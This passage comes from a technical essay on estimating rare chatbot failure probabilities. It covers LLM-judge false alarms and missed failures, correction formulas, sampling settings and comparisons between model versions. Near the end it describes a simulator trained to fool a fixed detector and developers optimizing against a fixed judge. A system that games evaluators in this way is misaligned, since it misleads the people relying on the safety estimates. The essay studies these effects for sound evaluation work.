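| 10⁻² | 0.0110 | 9% |
| 10⁻³ | 0.0020 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0011 | 91% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00101 | 99% |

In the last row, twisted sequential Monte Carlo could estimate 0.00101 very accurately and still overstate the failure rate by a factor of a hundred. The twist would learn to predict flags, so about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations it found would be harmless ones that the judge flagged by mistake.

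*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect for attacks that sample up to 10,000 replies and keep the one a judge rates most likely to be harmful. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of samples. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged, and found that, on average, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on these replies. Such replies are unusually hard to judge, so this result understates how well judges do on ordinary conversations. But a twisted sampler's output would consist largely of such hard cases.

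False alarms often follow a recognizable pattern. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked 500 replies that a judge had already rated. They found 314 harmless, but the judge had flagged 43 of these, or 14 percent. In all 43, the model refused clearly and then explained the danger or suggested something safer. The sample was stratified, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower, but it would have to be more than a hundred times lower to reach one in 1,000. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds judges less reliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harms such as violence.

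The tester can correct for false alarms by having people review the flagged conversations and multiplying the estimate by the share they confirm, with each conversation weighted by its particle's final weight. If there are several runs, each run's share is also weighted by that run's estimate. In the last row of the table, reviewers would confirm about 1 percent, so the corrected estimate would be 0.00101 × 0.0099 ≈ 10⁻⁵. The corrected estimate is unbiased for the probability of a confirmed failure, because it equals what the same run would have returned if the judge had flagged only the confirmed cases.

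If only 1 percent of flagged cases are real failures, estimating that share with a relative error of 30 percent takes about 1,100 independent reviews, and more if many particles share an opening. The reviewers also have to be very accurate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers rechecked 90 labels from hired annotators and agreed with 95 percent of them. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the false alarms, the corrected estimate would be six times too high. Reviewing only the confirmed cases a second time would remove most of this error. The tester could then retrain the twist on the cases confirmed twice, switch to a stricter judge and start a fresh run.

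Another correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen or adjusted-count method, works from the judge's error rates:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, uses this formula and also resamples the human-labeled data, so its intervals account for uncertainty in r and f. The method suits common behaviors, but when p = 10⁻⁵ and f = 10⁻³, overestimating f by 1 percent reduces the corrected estimate to zero. Measuring f that precisely would require people to label about ten million harmless conversations.

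### Failures that the judge misses

Reviewing flagged conversations can't recover failures that the judge missed, because those conversations have a final weight of zero. If the judge catches half of all failures, the corrected estimate averages half the true failure probability.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied missed failures in their own company's product, which takes food and drink orders over several turns. In one set of tests, the automatic check caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another, it passed all 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The language model judge had often described such problems in its notes, but the pass-or-fail check ignored the judge's scores. The misses were therefore mostly due to the check's design, and other products may not share this fault.

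The judge did better on errors visible in one reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than on errors that depend on several turns. In one multi-turn scenario, a customer with dairy items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy and then asks to confirm the order. A judge that scores each reply separately would probably miss similar failures in a safety test, and if it flagged nothing at all, no correction could recover the true failure rate.

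To estimate the failures the judge misses, the tester can have people review a random sample of the unflagged finished conversations. The tester then gives each reviewed conversation the weight it would have had if the judge had flagged it. The resulting estimate is unbiased but noisy, because the twist has steered the particles toward conversations the judge flags.

A written rule doesn't avoid the problem either. The airline and retail tasks that Zhou and colleagues used come with a rule that compares the final database with the expected one. The human customers judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

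### Settings that change the probability

The chatbot's settings are also part of the definition. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a token has probability 0.001 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, lowering the temperature to 0.7 reduces its probability to about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 19 times lower. A failure that needs two such tokens becomes about 370 times rarer.

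The prompt and the behavior affect the probability at least as much. Xun and colleagues held the model and its settings fixed in PosteriorBench, and the probability still ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹ across 108 pairs of opening message and behavior. It was below 10⁻⁵ in the other 32 pairs. The benchmark's 50-token limit is also part of each definition of failure, since a reply whose first swear word would have come at token 60 counts as clean.

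A system prompt changes the input to every reply, so a chatbot for customer service and one for companionship have different failure probabilities even if they run on the same model. Stored memory also changes the input. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory estimates the risk for new users, and the risk for someone with two years of saved notes may be higher or lower.

The lengths of simulated conversations should follow a distribution rather than be fixed at a single number. Suppose that the chance of failure at each turn grows in proportion to the turn number, and that 95 percent of conversations last 5 turns and the rest last 40. The long conversations then account for about three quarters of all failures. A test in which every conversation lasts 7 turns, close to the average, would give an estimate of about half the true failure probability. In the study of real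 and simulated conversations by Liu and colleagues, the simulators had to continue for at least four turns and stop after ten, so the results could not include a failure at turn 30.

The content of the turns also matters. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses test conversations of 12 to 76 turns and separately varies their length, the amount of irrelevant talk and how informal the wording is. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch, talks about other things for more than 40 turns, then asks for flower recommendations. A chatbot that has lost track of the cat may suggest lilies, which are poisonous to cats, and a five-turn test is too short to produce this failure.

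### False precision and comparisons between versions

A critic could reasonably call an estimate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ with a 10 percent error falsely precise. Suppose the simulator, the profile frequencies and the judge could each independently shift p up or down by a factor of three. If we treat each shift as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, p is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7. A sampling error of 30 percent raises this to 6.9. Reducing the sampling error to 10 percent takes nine times as many particles but barely changes the total uncertainty, lowering the factor from 6.9 to 6.7.

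This criticism of the absolute number is right, but the usual reply is that a developer often only needs to know whether a new version is safer than the old one. If the simulator and judge make both estimates three times too low, the ratio between them is still correct. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) follows this logic by using the same simulator, instructions and settings for every chatbot, while letting the simulated user react to each chatbot's replies. Such comparisons can reveal real differences. On one of Kim and colleagues' mathematics problems, two models that were both more than 99.9 percent accurate had error rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent. However, harm is harder to judge than the answer to a mathematics problem.

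The reply fails when the distortion differs between versions, and false alarms cause this even if the judge treats both versions alike. Suppose the true failure probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ while the false-alarm rate f stays at 10⁻³. The share of flagged conversations drops by less than 1 percent, which hides a tenfold improvement. If the new version's style also raises f to 1.1 × 10⁻³, the new version looks 9 percent worse. For example, *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) notes that Claude uses words such as "manipulation pattern" more often than other models, so a judge that reacts to this vocabulary would inflate Claude's rate the most. Reviewing the flagged conversations from both versions corrects for false alarms, but not for a difference in missed failures.

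Comparisons between versions can also reverse when the mix of users changes. In the next table, the new version fails one-fifth as often as the old one for the dangerous profile (2 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³) but five times as often for everyone else (5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁶).

| Share of users with the dangerous profile | p for the old version | p for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
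| 0.5% | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

Whether the new version is safer overall depends on whether more than half a percent of users fit the dangerous profile. Published rankings also vary with the tasks and users tested. None of the 22 model configurations that Ye and colleagues tested was best at all six of their tasks. Scores published by Yang and colleagues imply that SoulChat2.0 led PsyChat on safety by about 1.7 points out of 5 with cooperative help-seekers, but by only 0.3 with difficult ones.

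Fixed conditions also lose their value if the developer optimizes against them. Gul and colleagues found that a simulator trained to fool an unchanging detector succeeded within 75 training steps. It did so by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations, without becoming more natural. A developer who keeps selecting chatbot versions with the same simulator and judge could likewise lower the estimate without making the chatbot safer for real users. Keeping a second simulator and judge out of development gives some protection.

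Zhou and colleagues recommend that real people also carry out a subset of the simulated tasks. No affordable study with people could measure a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, but a few hundred participants could show how often users repeat a request after a refusal. The tester could then check the simulator against that rate.
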